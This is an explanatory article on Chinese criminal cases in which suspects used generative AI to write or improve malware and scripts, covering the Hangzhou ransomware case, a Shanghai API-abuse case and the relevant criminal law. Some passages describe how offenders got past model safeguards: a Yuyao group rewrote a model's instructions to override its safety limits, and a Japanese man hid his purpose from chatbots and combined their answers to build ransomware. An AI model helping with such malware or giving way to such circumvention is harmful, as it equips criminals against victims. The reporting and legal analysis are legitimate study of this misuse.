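# Chinese police cases of generative AI used to write malware and commit cybercrime

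## What happened in the Hangzhou ransomware case of 2023?

Since late 2023, Chinese authorities have reported several criminal cases in which suspects used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help write code for computer crime. ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI released to the public at the end of 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write prose and computer code. Some of the code in these cases was malware, which is software written to damage, control or steal from a computer without its owner's consent. Most public information about the cases comes from police, prosecutors and courts, or from state media repeating their accounts.

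The best known of these cases comes from Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. On 28 December 2023, the state news agency Xinhua reported that police there had caught four people who attacked a company's servers and demanded a ransom, using ChatGPT in the process. *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests*, Feng's article for the South China Morning Post, described it as the first such case in China.

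### From the locked servers to the arrests

Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023) gives the most complete timeline. On 20 November 2023, a company in Hangzhou's Shangcheng district told local police that ransomware had hit its servers and that its systems no longer worked. The attackers demanded 20,000 USDT (Tether), a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, worth about $20,000. The press has not named the company.

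Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files or systems so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. It usually does this with two layers of encryption. The security specialist Bai Jun described the design in *安全预警！“Sorry”勒索病毒频繁出现* (方, 2026), a Chinese television report on a newer strain. The program generates a random key on the victim's machine and encrypts the files with it. A second kind of encryption then protects that key, and only the attacker has what is needed to undo it. Bai said this is why an analyst can fully examine a complete sample of the program and still not find a way to unlock the files. Many gangs now also copy the data before they lock it, which gives them a second threat to make.

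The Shangcheng police extracted the malicious program from the company's servers and analysed it for evidence, which did not necessarily help to recover the files. The press did not report whether the company recovered its data or paid the ransom. The police also studied the cryptocurrency addresses the attackers had given for payment. Transfers of USDT leave a public record, which can help investigators if the money passes through an exchange that records its customers' identities. The police did not explain how they linked an address to a name, but they identified two suspects by analysing the program and the addresses.

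On 30 November police arrested two people in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, and the next day they arrested two more in Beijing. Pandaily's *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case*, which cites the Hangzhou Public Security Bureau, gives the surnames of the Hohhot pair as Han and Qi and those of the Beijing pair as Li and Hao. The South China Morning Post put all four arrests in late November, which differs by a day for the Beijing pair. Either way, the last arrest came less than two weeks after the company's report. The case became public four weeks later.

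The officers belonged to the cyber police, the Chinese police branch for computer crime. Provinces, cities and districts have their own units, directed by the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. *净网专项行动丨公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (2026), published by 新华网 (Xinhua's website), reproduces a bureau bulletin on ten "typical cases" from local units, which show the range of their work. In one, a gang ran scripts to grab hospital appointments for resale. In another, a gang sold circuit boards for falsifying fuel pump readings. A third was a ransomware case in Jiaxing, also in Zhejiang. The bulletin mentions AI in only one of the ten cases, in which thieves broke into a company's AI servers and sold the access keys.

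All ten entries in the same bulletin, covering 79 suspects, end by stating that local police have taken "criminal compulsory measures" against the people concerned. The phrase covers every restraint that Chinese law allows on a suspect before trial, from bail through detention to formal arrest. It does not by itself mean that a suspect has been convicted or is even in custody. Police can detain a suspect on their own authority for a limited time, but for a formal arrest they need the approval of the procuratorate, the prosecuting authority, which later also decides whether to bring the case to court.

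English-language reports tend to use "arrested" for all of these stages, and they did so here. 奇安信 (2024), a security company known in English as Qi-Anxin, printed a Chinese summary of the Xinhua report in its house magazine. The summary uses the word "caught" (抓捕) for the four suspects, not the legal term for formal arrest (逮捕). In December 2023, the public learned that police had four suspects and believed the case solved, but no court had yet ruled on it.

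### What the suspects admitted

According to the police, the four confessed. The admissions, as Xinhua gave them and as the other outlets repeated them, run through six steps:

1. They wrote versions of the ransomware.
2. They optimised the program with the help of ChatGPT.
3. They scanned for vulnerabilities, that is, they searched for weaknesses through which they could enter a system.
4. They broke in and obtained access rights.
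5. They planted the ransomware.
6. They carried out the extortion.

The police mentioned ChatGPT only at the second step, where they said it helped improve ransomware that the suspects had written. A chatbot could also have helped with several other steps, such as drafting a ransom note or interpreting the output of a scan, but the police did not allege that it had. Headlines were less precise. Global Times described the suspects in its headline as "using ChatGPT to blackmail", which places the tool at the sixth step instead of the second.

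"Optimise" is a vague word. It could refer to routine programming tasks, such as fixing errors, making code faster, tidying it up or translating it into another programming language. It could also refer to changes meant to hide a program from antivirus software, which would be more serious. The police account does not specify which kind of help the suspects sought.

In the Chinese summary that 奇安信 printed, the four admitted to dividing these tasks among themselves, a detail that the South China Morning Post and Global Times left out. It is therefore quite possible that only one of them used ChatGPT, and the accounts do not identify which one.

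The police said all four held qualifications in network security and had worked for large internet companies. They might have been able to build the program without a chatbot, which matters a great deal in judging how much the AI contributed.

It is worth keeping in mind what kind of evidence this is. The confession reached the public through the police, in one sentence of a news report, and the press coverage carried no statement from the suspects or their lawyers. That is no particular reason to think it false. The suspects had little to gain by inventing a role for ChatGPT, and the police had the program itself to check against. But nobody outside the investigation can test the claim, because the material that would allow it never came out:

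- the prompts, meaning what the suspects typed into ChatGPT, and the answers they got;
- the version of the model, which matters because in 2023 free users had an older model, GPT-3.5, while paying users could choose the considerably stronger GPT-4;
- the code of the ransomware, before or after the optimisation;
- whether ChatGPT refused any of the requests, and if so how the suspects got round the refusal.

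Companies that run such models sometimes publish a little more. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts that had tried to use the model to develop and refine malware. The users were working on a remote-access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control a machine), tools for stealing login details and features for evading detection, among other things. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because posts in the groups' Telegram channel showed off the activity. This summary comes from an interested party, but it identifies components the users wanted help with, which the 2023 reports on the Hangzhou case do not.

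### ChatGPT's status in China

The police did not say how the four suspects in the Hangzhou case got access to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer the service in China and blocked internet addresses there and in Hong Kong. Feng reported that some people got around the restrictions with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and a phone number from a region that OpenAI supported. The Chinese government had also been trying to curb access to foreign generative AI. The South China Morning Post called the situation a legal grey area. It cited the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, which saw "compliance risks" for Chinese companies that built or rented VPNs to reach OpenAI's services.

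Feng noted that the Xinhua report did not make clear whether the authorities treated the use of ChatGPT as an offence in itself or only as a detail of how the suspects worked. The other accounts from that December do not settle this either. They describe extortion using ransomware, and Chinese law had suitable offences for that long before chatbots existed.

The police had reasons to mention the chatbot whether or not it mattered legally. In February 2023 the Beijing police had warned that ChatGPT could "commit crimes and spread rumours". In May police in the north-western province of Gansu detained a man on suspicion of using it to invent a news story about a train crash. The story drew more than 15,000 clicks. Chinese police had therefore held someone over ChatGPT before the Hangzhou case, but the link to malware was new. It made a fairly ordinary ransomware case (one victim and a demand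 of $20,000) nationally newsworthy.

### The verdict

A court later ruled on what is almost certainly the same case, but the ruling drew much less attention. ChainCatcher's *A digital currency extortion case in Hangzhou is being heard* (2025), published on the cryptocurrency news site on 19 May, relays a report from the newspaper Guangzhou Daily. Despite its headline, it describes a judgment already given. The People's Court of Shangcheng District had sentenced four defendants to between three and seven and a half years in prison for extortion and for infringing citizens' personal information.

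The item does not name ChatGPT or refer to the 2023 announcement, so the match is an inference, though a strong one. The district is the same, as are the number of people, four, and the main culprit's surname, Qi. The defendants had been cybersecurity engineers. They turned to ransomware at the end of 2023, and police caught them that December in "Inner Mongolia, Beijing, and other locations". The date is slightly off for the two caught in Hohhot on 30 November, and the "other locations" are new, but a short second-hand item could easily blur both details. The sourcing is weaker, because the account of the sentences and offences relies on a trade site's digest of a newspaper article, not on the text of the judgment.

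If the match holds, the case went beyond the one ransom demand that the police publicised in 2023. The group had earlier made money by illegally scraping personal information, which accounts for the second offence and means that the prison terms were not for the ransomware alone. The police also found that the group had attacked two other victims besides the company in Shangcheng, and they put the total at more than 330,000 yuan in cryptocurrency. The publicised demand of 20,000 USDT was worth roughly 140,000 yuan at the time, so the total must include more than that demand.

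A person can commit either offence without AI, and the item does not suggest that the court treated the use of AI as a crime. The item mentions AI once, in a sentence about how careful the group was to avoid investigators: its members hid their tracks behind proxy servers abroad and used AI to optimise the virus's code. Read strictly, that would make the optimisation a way of escaping detection, which is more specific than anything the police said in 2023. The writer may equally have combined two separate facts about the group's methods while condensing an earlier summary.

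This was a first-instance judgment, so the four defendants could appeal to a higher court under Chinese law. ChainCatcher does not mention whether any of them did.

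## In which later cases did AI write the code?

In the Hangzhou case, police said only that ChatGPT had helped to optimise a program. Shanghai prosecutors were more specific about a man convicted of stealing an AI platform's services. In autumn 2026, they said he had used AI to write one of his scripts and to make another. The authorities released only his surname, Zong.

Zong's scripts count as AI-assisted code, meaning code that a suspect wrote, improved or corrected with a large language model. They were not malware in the usual sense, because they did not infect anyone's computer. Of the later cases below, his is the only one in which officials said that AI wrote code. There may well be others in the notices that local police and procuratorates published, particularly in 2024 and 2025.

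### Zong's resale business

The procuratorate of Shanghai's Xuhui district brought the case and supplied most of the information in press reports. *揭秘上海首起利用AI盗用大模型算力案，多次升级防护系统均被AI破解* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, describes the victim as a company whose platform gives access to several AI models. Users log in and spend points to generate images and videos, and the platform pays the models' makers for each use.

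Zong already had some technical skill. In December 2025 he taught himself to call AI platforms through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. He found an interface that the platform did not open to outsiders and built his own website on top of it. Customers paid him low prices for images and videos, and his site passed their requests to the platform, which generated the content at its own expense. Song Shanshan, who leads the Xuhui procuratorate's AI team, compared this to stealing the platform's electricity.

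The company went to the police in March 2026, and they caught him. By then he had made more than 290,000 unauthorised calls and earned about 34,000 yuan (a little under $5,000) from selling the service, or roughly 0.12 yuan per call. The Xuhui court convicted him of illegally obtaining data from a computer system. It sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for three years, and fined him 40,000 yuan.

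### What the AI did

The company kept adding defences between December and March, and Zong kept getting past them. According to the prosecutors, AI helped him at three points.

Zong first had AI write a script to register accounts automatically. He bought a large number of email addresses, signed up nearly 300,000 free accounts, and rotated his calls among them. The company responded by limiting registrations per IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Zong used AI tools to get round the limit.

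In January 2026 the company added a signature check. The prosecutors did not explain how it worked, but such a signature is usually a code that the official app calculates and attaches to each request so that the server can reject requests from anywhere else. Zong used AI tools to make a script that forged the signatures automatically, and his requests went through again.

The prosecutors said outright that AI wrote the registration script, and they said nearly the same of the signature script. For the IP limit, they mentioned only "AI tools", which might mean more code or advice on what to try. They did not credit AI with finding the private interface or building the resale site. The press reports do not name the AI tool or include Zong's prompts or the resulting code.

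网易's *用AI打败AI，这也行？* (2026), a copy on the portal NetEase of a longer article from the same Shanghai site, describes the case as a battle of AI against AI. 检察日报's *用AI攻破AI，“薅”算力被判刑* (2026), from the national prosecutors' newspaper, has a similar headline. This is a bit misleading because, although the company sold AI, registration limits and signature checks are ordinary web security, and the prosecutors did not describe any of the defences as AI.

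### 300,000 accounts or 4 million?

Reports disagree about how many accounts were registered. Prosecutors put the number at nearly 300,000. *上海首例AI盗用算力案一审宣判，男子用超400万个账号“薅羊毛”获刑三年* (2026), from the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻), reports that early in 2026 the company noticed a sudden influx of more than 4 million users, all registered from one IP address, on two of its apps for video and graphic design. A company representative said the culprits were collecting the free points that new users receive and pooling them for sale.

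*男子用 AI 破解 AI 平台接口* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), also gives both figures. Both outlets say in their headlines that Zong used 4 million accounts, and neither explains why the figures differ.

The smaller figure, nearly 300,000 accounts, fits the rest of the case better. With just over 290,000 calls, that is about one call per account, which would make sense if a new user's free points covered only an image or two. If Zong had used 4 million accounts, more than nine in ten would never have made a call. The company may have counted registrations that it blocked or that Zong never used, but this is a guess.

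A smaller discrepancy concerns when the company found out. 上观新闻 says it discovered abnormal data only in March, while 界面新闻 says it noticed the flood of users at the start of the year. The second account is more plausible because the company had already spent months adding defences against someone.

### Public content or a private interface

After police caught him, Zong argued that the platform's content was not encrypted and that anyone could see it in a browser. 界面新闻 quoted him as saying, "I thought it was all public and could be used." His argument has some basis, because a browser has to exchange data with a site to show anything, and a technically minded user can watch that exchange without breaking in.

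Song answered that Zong did not have permission and could hardly claim not to know it. The platform had never sold access through an API, and its user agreement explicitly banned automated scraping and bypassing verification. The platform had also already banned his accounts in batches for breaking the rules. The bans are the strongest evidence that he knew. He may not have read the user agreement, but losing accounts in bulk was fair warning before he built a way around the next barrier.

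The prosecutors also said that automated calls made with AI are not in themselves a crime, and they drew a line between two situations:

- **An open API.** The platform offers the interface officially, issues keys and agrees on a price. If a customer exceeds the permitted use or does not pay, the dispute would generally go first to contract law or unfair-competition law.
- **A private interface.** The platform has not opened it for commercial use. Someone who reverse-engineers it, forges credentials and breaks through protections to take data in bulk for profit enters the territory of criminal law.

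Zong's conduct closely matches the second description. But the line comes from prosecutors explaining the case to the press. The reports do not quote the court's reasoning, so the judges may have convicted him on narrower grounds. The verdict came from a court of first instance, and the reports do not mention an appeal.

The prosecutors clearly wanted other people to learn from the case. Xuhui is home to thousands of AI companies, and Song said founders often ask her what limits apply to calling other companies' models. In the version 网易 carried, the prosecutors said the case mattered less for convicting one man than for establishing that the law protects computing power and that using someone else's interface requires authorisation. They called Zong's business "computing-power arbitrage" because he sold the same service as the platform without paying for model training, hardware or maintenance.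 They also warned that AI was making such crimes much easier. This explains why the case was so widely publicised. The account of the scripts may still be accurate, but it comes from only one side.

### Ticket software with human authors

Ticket touts have long used scripts that run many accounts at once. A case from Zhenjiang, in Jiangsu province, is a useful comparison because it involved the same offence as Zong's. 央视新闻's *法治在线丨演唱会开票即“秒空”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a group that bought more than 20,000 concert tickets over 18 months and made about 5.95 million yuan. Prosecutors attributed the software to a programmer named Sun, who had left a job in software maintenance to work on it.

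Sun's program could log in to more than a hundred accounts on one computer and disguised its IP addresses. He updated it whenever the ticket platforms changed their systems. His defence lawyers argued that the software still placed orders through the official platform and only skipped some steps. The prosecutors replied that entering a system without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised, is enough for the offence. In July 2026 Sun received three years in prison, suspended for three years and three months, and a fine of 140,000 yuan.

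In August 2026 the Beijing police announced a similar case involving tickets and reservations for tourist sites. They had detained ten people after raids in five provinces on 30 July. The police said two of the suspects had written and sold programs for several official booking systems. They did not mention AI.

Zong used AI to write the kind of program that other offenders wrote themselves or got from a programmer. A notice about an automated script is not evidence that AI wrote the script unless the authorities say it did.

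### The ministry's bulletins of 2026

In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published two sets of typical cases that might be expected to mention AI-assisted code. The first, published on 16 June, concerned "Silver Fox", a remote-access trojan that targets employees, especially in finance departments. It also lets criminals steal passwords and intercept verification codes sent by text message. *公安部网安局公布五起打击“银狐”木马病毒典型案例*, in the national legal newspaper 法治日报, lists five cases with 63 suspects in all.

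| Police force | What police said the group did | Suspects | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jilin | Developed a variant, evaded security checks, sent phishing emails in bulk | 27 | over 7 million yuan |
| Hangzhou | Made and sold the trojan, took online assets | 5 | over 3 million yuan |
| Shandong | Built phishing sites offering infected installers | 15 | over 3 million yuan |
| Guangdong | Spread the trojan online | 13 | over 200,000 yuan |
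| Jiaxing | Hid the trojan in installers for genuine social apps | 3 | over 200,000 yuan |

The ministry did not mention AI in any of the five cases. 央视新闻's longer text, *多人被采取刑事强制措施，5起打击“银狐”木马病毒典型案例公布* (2026), adds advice for the public, such as checking the address of a download site and disconnecting an infected computer, but does not mention AI either.

The second bulletin, of 30 November, contains the ten hacking cases that 新华网 reproduced. Several besides the hospital-appointment case involved custom software, but the ministry did not attribute any of that code to AI. In Nanjing, suspects put trojans on second-hand routers, resold the routers, and used them as a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. In Zibo, Shandong province, a group of 35 made trojans and spread them through phishing sites.

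The bulletins are weak evidence that AI was not prominent in these 15 investigations, and they are not evidence that the suspects did without it. They give each case only two or three sentences, mostly about what the group did and how it made money, and an investigator may not know or care how a suspect produced a program. A language model could have helped the Jilin group with both its new variant and its bulk emails. But AI makes a case more newsworthy, as the Hangzhou police had found, so a force with clear evidence of it would have some reason to mention it.

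### AI as the target

One of the ten November cases involved the theft of access keys from a company's AI servers. Police in Mianyang, Sichuan province, took criminal compulsory measures against nine people in a group led by a suspect named Gong. The police did not say that the group had used AI to get into the servers.

Like Zong, Gong's group sold computing power that another company was paying for. The group allegedly took control of the servers, while Zong sent the platform requests that looked legitimate. Zong also used code written by AI to steal the AI computing power. A count of Chinese "AI crimes" that included both cases without separating thefts of AI from uses of AI to write code would overstate how often AI is known to have written the code.

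### AI as the author of text and images

The train-crash story from Gansu in 2023 involved no AI-written code. According to the police statement in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT*, a news report from that May, a man surnamed Hong fed elements of old trending stories into ChatGPT and had it produce different versions of the same false report to get past a duplication check on Baijiahao, a publishing platform. AI later helped Zong evade an automated filter too, but Hong used it to reword an article.

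The story claimed that a train had killed nine people on 25 April. In *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, Hamilton (2023) reported that 21 accounts spread it. The police searched Hong's home and took compulsory measures against him. Hamilton described the case as one of the first enforcement actions under rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The rules, which took effect that January, prohibit using the technology to produce fake news.

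In 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, explains why it convicted six people in a more recent case. They ran a paid service for obscene chats and pictures. Their leader, Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large games company. The group overrode the safety limits of an existing model and opened the service on a foreign platform in January 2025. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in $24,000. Although the word "training" appears in the headline, the court mostly described changes to the model's standing instructions.

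The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court held that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants therefore controlled what the model produced. It convicted them of producing obscene material for profit, not of a computer crime. Their prison sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

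## What crimes are the suspects charged with?

The Yuyao court convicted the chat service's operators of an offence that long predates generative AI, and Chinese authorities have also applied older offences to AI-assisted code. The usual charges come from Articles 285 and 286 of the Criminal Law, which cover breaking into computer systems, controlling them, taking data from them and damaging them. Neither article mentions AI. Prosecutors have to prove what a suspect did to a system and how serious the result was, but they don't have to prove how the suspect obtained the code.

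### Articles 285 and 286

The Ministry of Public Security printed both articles at the end of its November bulletin on hacking, which 新华网 reproduced.

| Offence | Provision | Basic range | Range for the gravest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering systems used for state affairs, defence or advanced science | 285, first paragraph | up to 3 years | none |
| Taking data from other systems, or controlling them | 285, second paragraph | up to 3 years, a fine, or both | 3 to 7 years and a fine |
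| Supplying programs or tools for intrusion or control | 285, third paragraph | up to 3 years, a fine, or both | 3 to 7 years and a fine |
| Disrupting a system's functions so that it stops working normally | 286, first paragraph | up to 5 years | 5 years or more |
| Deleting, altering or adding data or applications | 286, second paragraph | up to 5 years | 5 years or more |
| Making or spreading viruses and other destructive programs | 286, third paragraph | up to 5 years | 5 years or more |

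Apart from the first, all these offences require "serious" circumstances or consequences, and the higher range requires "especially serious" ones. The Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases of Endangering Computer Information System Security* (2011) defines both terms. For taking data or controlling systems, a case is serious if the offender gained 5,000 yuan (about $700), caused losses of 10,000 yuan, controlled 20 computers, or obtained 500 sets of login details (ten if they were for payment or trading accounts). Five times any of these figures makes the case especially serious. The money thresholds for damaging a system are the same.

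The interpretation took effect on 1 September 2011 and still appears to apply. In September 2023, the legal scholars Yu and Song (2023) discussed its tests of unlawful gain and economic loss as current law in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定*, and there is no sign that anything has replaced it since.

The offences are broad partly because the interpretation counts any equipment that processes data automatically as a computer system. In cases from the November bulletin, police in Chongqing used the offence of supplying intrusion tools against a gang that sold rigged electronic scales, and police in Fujian used Article 286 against people who had falsified vehicle emissions tests. Yu and Song warn that courts tend to use Article 286 as a catch-all for conduct that belongs under other offences. They would narrow it by dropping unlawful gain as a test of seriousness, because a large profit does not show that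 a system was badly damaged.

### Writing and selling malicious code

Under Article 286's paragraph on destructive programs, writing malware is a crime only if the program disrupts computers and the consequences are serious. Under the 2011 interpretation, the consequences can count as serious if the program ended up on 20 computers, its maker supplied it to others ten times, or it earned 5,000 yuan.

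This paragraph of the law would probably not apply to someone who had a chatbot write ransomware and then left it unused on a laptop. Prosecutors could try charging the person under the general provision on preparing a crime, but they would have to show that the person meant to use the program. In Japan, by contrast, a court convicted a man who had made malware with AI, because writing it was itself an offence.

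Selling code is riskier. Ji and Yang (2023) reported on a Shanghai case that did not involve AI. Chen, a former programmer, wanted to download all the videos of his daughter that he had posted on a short-video platform, which only allowed him to download them one by one. He found a way around this and began selling the algorithm for 1,000 yuan. Later he bought algorithms from others and used them to get past the verification programs of several platforms. A court in Minhang district sentenced him to 18 months in prison for supplying programs for intrusion. Two other defendants received suspended terms of eight and ten months.

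Chen's algorithms did much the same job as the script Zong used to forge signatures. If Zong had sold that script instead of using it, he could have faced the same charge as Chen, and AI's role in helping to make the script would not have mattered.

### Ransomware as damage or as extortion

Ransomware can fit two offences at once. Locking the files alters data and stops a system from working, which falls under Article 286. Demanding money to unlock them is extortion under Article 274, and the sentence for extortion depends mainly on the sum. A "relatively large" amount carries up to three years in prison, a "huge" amount three to ten years, and an "especially huge" amount at least ten. Each province sets its own thresholds within national limits, which are 30,000 to 100,000 yuan for a "huge" amount and 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for an "especially huge" one.

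When the same conduct fits two offences, Chinese courts generally convict only of the one with the heavier penalty. For ransomware, which offence is heavier depends on the size of the ransom. If a victim paid about 140,000 yuan, the sum demanded in Hangzhou, extortion would normally carry three to ten years in prison. The damage offence under Article 286 would be the heavier charge, carrying at least five years, because the gain is far above the 25,000 yuan that makes a case especially serious. If the ransom reaches the top extortion band, extortion becomes the heavier charge because its minimum sentence is then ten years.

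Damaging a computer system can also be the easier charge if the victim refuses to pay. The extortion is then only an attempt, for which a court may reduce the sentence, but the damage is complete.

Under Article 287, anyone who uses a computer to commit fraud, theft or another crime is punishable under the provision on that crime. A court can rely on this to treat ransomware simply as extortion. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the article settles which charge applies when offences overlap, or only confirms that the ordinary offences also apply to crimes committed by computer.

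Two cases from Zhejiang were handled differently. In Jiaxing, the police treated a ransomware case as damage to a computer system. According to the ministry's bulletin, a suspect named Li unlawfully obtained login details for company servers, disrupted the systems and used this to extort money. This is the police's classification, in a bulletin about hacking, and prosecutors may choose another charge or add one.

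The police reported no charges when they announced the Hangzhou arrests in 2023. If the judgment that ChainCatcher relayed in 2025 concerns the same four people, the court convicted them of extortion and of infringing personal information. The total of more than 330,000 yuan falls in the range where provinces set the threshold for the top sentencing band for extortion. But the longest sentence was seven and a half years for both offences together, which suggests that the court used the middle band. Article 286 would have been the heavier charge in that band, so the court may have followed Article 287 or seen the case as extortion in substance.

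### Zong's sentence

Zong's offence, illegally obtaining data from a computer system, comes under the second paragraph of Article 285. It covers the use of "other technical means", as well as break-ins, to get data that a system stores, processes or transmits. Forging signatures to make a platform deliver images and videos fits that wording fairly well. Song's comparison with stolen electricity sounds more like a description of theft. The data offence may have been easier to prove, since the prosecutors could rely on Zong's earnings and did not have to price the computing power he used.

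上观新闻 reported that his unlawful gains were just over 34,000 yuan. That is above the 25,000 yuan threshold in the 2011 interpretation, so the case counted as especially serious, which carries three to seven years in prison and a compulsory fine. His sentence was about as lenient as that range allows. The court gave him the minimum of three years, which is also the longest prison term that Chinese law allows a court to suspend. It suspended the term for three years, the shortest probation period available for a term of that length, and fined him 40,000 yuan, slightly more than he had earned.

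Losses to the company of at least 50,000 yuan could also have put him there. The prosecutors did not publish a figure for the losses, but they may well have exceeded his profits, given how cheaply he resold the service.

AI probably affected Zong's sentence only indirectly. Without it, he might have failed to get past the registration limits and the signature check, and he would then have earned less. If he had earned less than 25,000 yuan and had not caused the company large losses, the maximum would have been three years and the court could have imposed much less. But a script he had written himself would have had the same effect. Sun, who wrote the ticket software himself, also received a suspended three-year term for the same offence. Two cases are limited evidence, but nothing in them suggests that the court in Shanghai imposed a longer sentence because of the use of AI.

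### What the law requires of AI companies and users

Even before a case reaches court, companies and users are subject to the interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures* (Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes them as China's first rules specifically for generative AI. The measures require companies to keep their services safe and reliable, and prohibit people from using the services for fraud and other illegal activities. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law must either warn the user or limit or end the service, and must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

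The measures do not mention malicious code or set a heavier punishment for crimes committed with AI. They also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, which excluded ChatGPT, so the reporting duty was unlikely to help in a case like the one in Hangzhou.

China then added AI to its main law on network security in an amendment dated 28 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). The new Article 20, quoted in Jin (2026), *促进人工智能健康发展*, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is a statement of policy that does not deal with AI-assisted code or make the use of AI an aggravating factor in a crime.

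The ministry's own bill goes further. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026) reports that the ministry published the draft on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March. The bill had been on the legislative agenda since 2021. Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) says it mainly targets the anonymous SIM cards, bank accounts and internet infrastructure that criminal groups rely on. The draft leaves its effective date blank, and by early December there was no sign that the legislature had adopted it.

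Article 42 of the draft law is the provision most relevant to the cases in which suspects used AI to write code. It would require AI providers to detect, prevent and block users who commit crimes with their services or generate malicious code in bulk. Providers would also have to keep records and report such users to the police. A provider that failed to do so could be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and the authorities could suspend its business.

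The duty covers any use of the service for crime, whether or not it is "in bulk". Such use is hard to recognise, because a script that registers accounts automatically looks much like one that a developer writes to test a sign-up page, and a user can ask for malware one harmless-looking function at a time. Providers also cannot monitor a model that a user downloads and runs on their own computer.

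Other parts of the draft would apply to conduct like Zong's whether or not AI was involved:

- Article 12 would prohibit people from registering accounts in large numbers by using tools such as IP switchers to get round a platform's rules. The police could confiscate the gains and impose a fine of up to ten times as much, without a criminal trial.
- Article 15 would require anyone who makes or sells software that can break into or control computers to register it with the authorities and record who buys it.
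- Article 40 would require companies that offer data interfaces to verify users, check their permissions and block unlawful calls. This would have put a duty on Zong's victim as well.

The draft does not create new prison sentences for these acts. It refers to existing criminal law for conduct that amounts to a crime, and none of its 68 articles makes using AI a reason for heavier punishment.

### The debate over new offences

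Gao, a deputy director of Beijing's public security bureau, and colleagues in the city's police argue that China has no unified AI statute, only rules scattered across laws and regulations of different rank, and few practical standards for enforcing them. Where current criminal law is inadequate for AI-related crime, they recommend new judicial interpretations, changes to the elements of existing offences and, if necessary, new offences.

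The paper makes a reasonable case about regulation but a weaker one about malicious code. It warns that ChatGPT can help people write such code, but its example of a poor legal fit is online rumours made with AI, which the authorities still have to pursue under provisions on defamation, fraud and the like. It does not identify an attack with AI-assisted code that Articles 285 and 286 failed to cover. The paper also reviews 1,071 categories of case that the police handle and judges that 214 of them, about a fifth, could involve AI, though this is not a count of actual cases. The estimate also shows how much AI-related conduct already fits the existing categories.

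Zhong (2026), in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行*, supports the view that current offences are enough when a person uses AI as a tool. Zhong, the chief prosecutor of Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang, writes that the elements of the crime stay the same in such cases and that prosecutors can apply the traditional charges directly. He still thinks the Criminal Law lacks offences designed for AI and that the rules on causation and fault need to be clearer. He is mainly concerned with systems that produce something illegal without a clear instruction from anyone. But in his example, the operators of an AI chat service in Shanghai had deliberately rewritten its instructions to get past the model's safety limits, so it was not hard to identify who was responsible.

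The suspects in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases could not plausibly say that the AI had acted on its own, because they wanted the code, knew what it was for and used it. A heavier penalty for using AI would be hard to justify by arguing that AI lets one person do more damage, because the thresholds are already based on the number of infected computers, gains and losses.

There is a better argument for making it a crime to write malware with intent to use it, because police could then act before an attack. An offence limited to AI would close only part of the gap in Article 286, because the same gap exists for malware written by hand. The broader offence would need an exception for security researchers, who write malicious programs to test defences.

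## How much did the AI contribute to the crimes?

Skill uplift is the extent to which an AI tool lets people commit crimes they could not have committed without it. China would have a stronger reason to create an offence for AI-assisted code if AI provided uplift than if it only saved time for people who already had the skills. Uplift increases the number of people who can write ransomware, whereas saving time leaves that number about the same, although each person may do more harm.

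A proper test of the AI's contribution would compare people of similar ability doing the same task, some with the AI tool and some without it. Criminal cases don't offer that comparison. At best they show how skilled an offender was, what the AI did and how far the offender got.

### Skilled offenders in China and a novice in Japan

The Hangzhou case fits the time-saving claim. All four suspects had qualifications in network security, and they told police they had used ChatGPT to optimise ransomware they had written. People with that training could probably have optimised it themselves, though more slowly.

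AI's contribution is harder to judge in Zong's case. He knew enough to find a private interface and build a website on top of it, and a script that registers accounts is routine work for someone with those skills. Forging the signatures probably took more skill, because he would have had to work out how the official app calculated them. The prosecutors did not say whether he had tried to do this without AI. Without AI he might have had to pay a programmer, as ticket touts do, and a business that earned only 34,000 yuan could hardly have afforded one. AI may therefore have made the crime worthwhile for Zong, even if he could have committed it without AI.

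The clearest candidate for a case in which AI gave an offender skills he lacked comes from Japan. On 25 October 2024, a court in Tokyo sentenced Hayashi to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for making ransomware with generative AI. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), an article from the security company's Japanese branch, notes that he had never worked in IT. Around 31 March 2023, he used several AI services to write the source code for a program that would encrypt files and display a demand for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said he had used an unofficial version of ChatGPT. He reportedly knew that official services had safeguards and chose services with weaker ones.

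Hayashi hid his purpose from the chatbots and combined their answers. According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, he told the news agency Kyodo that the code took him less than six hours. The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) quotes his confession: "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI."

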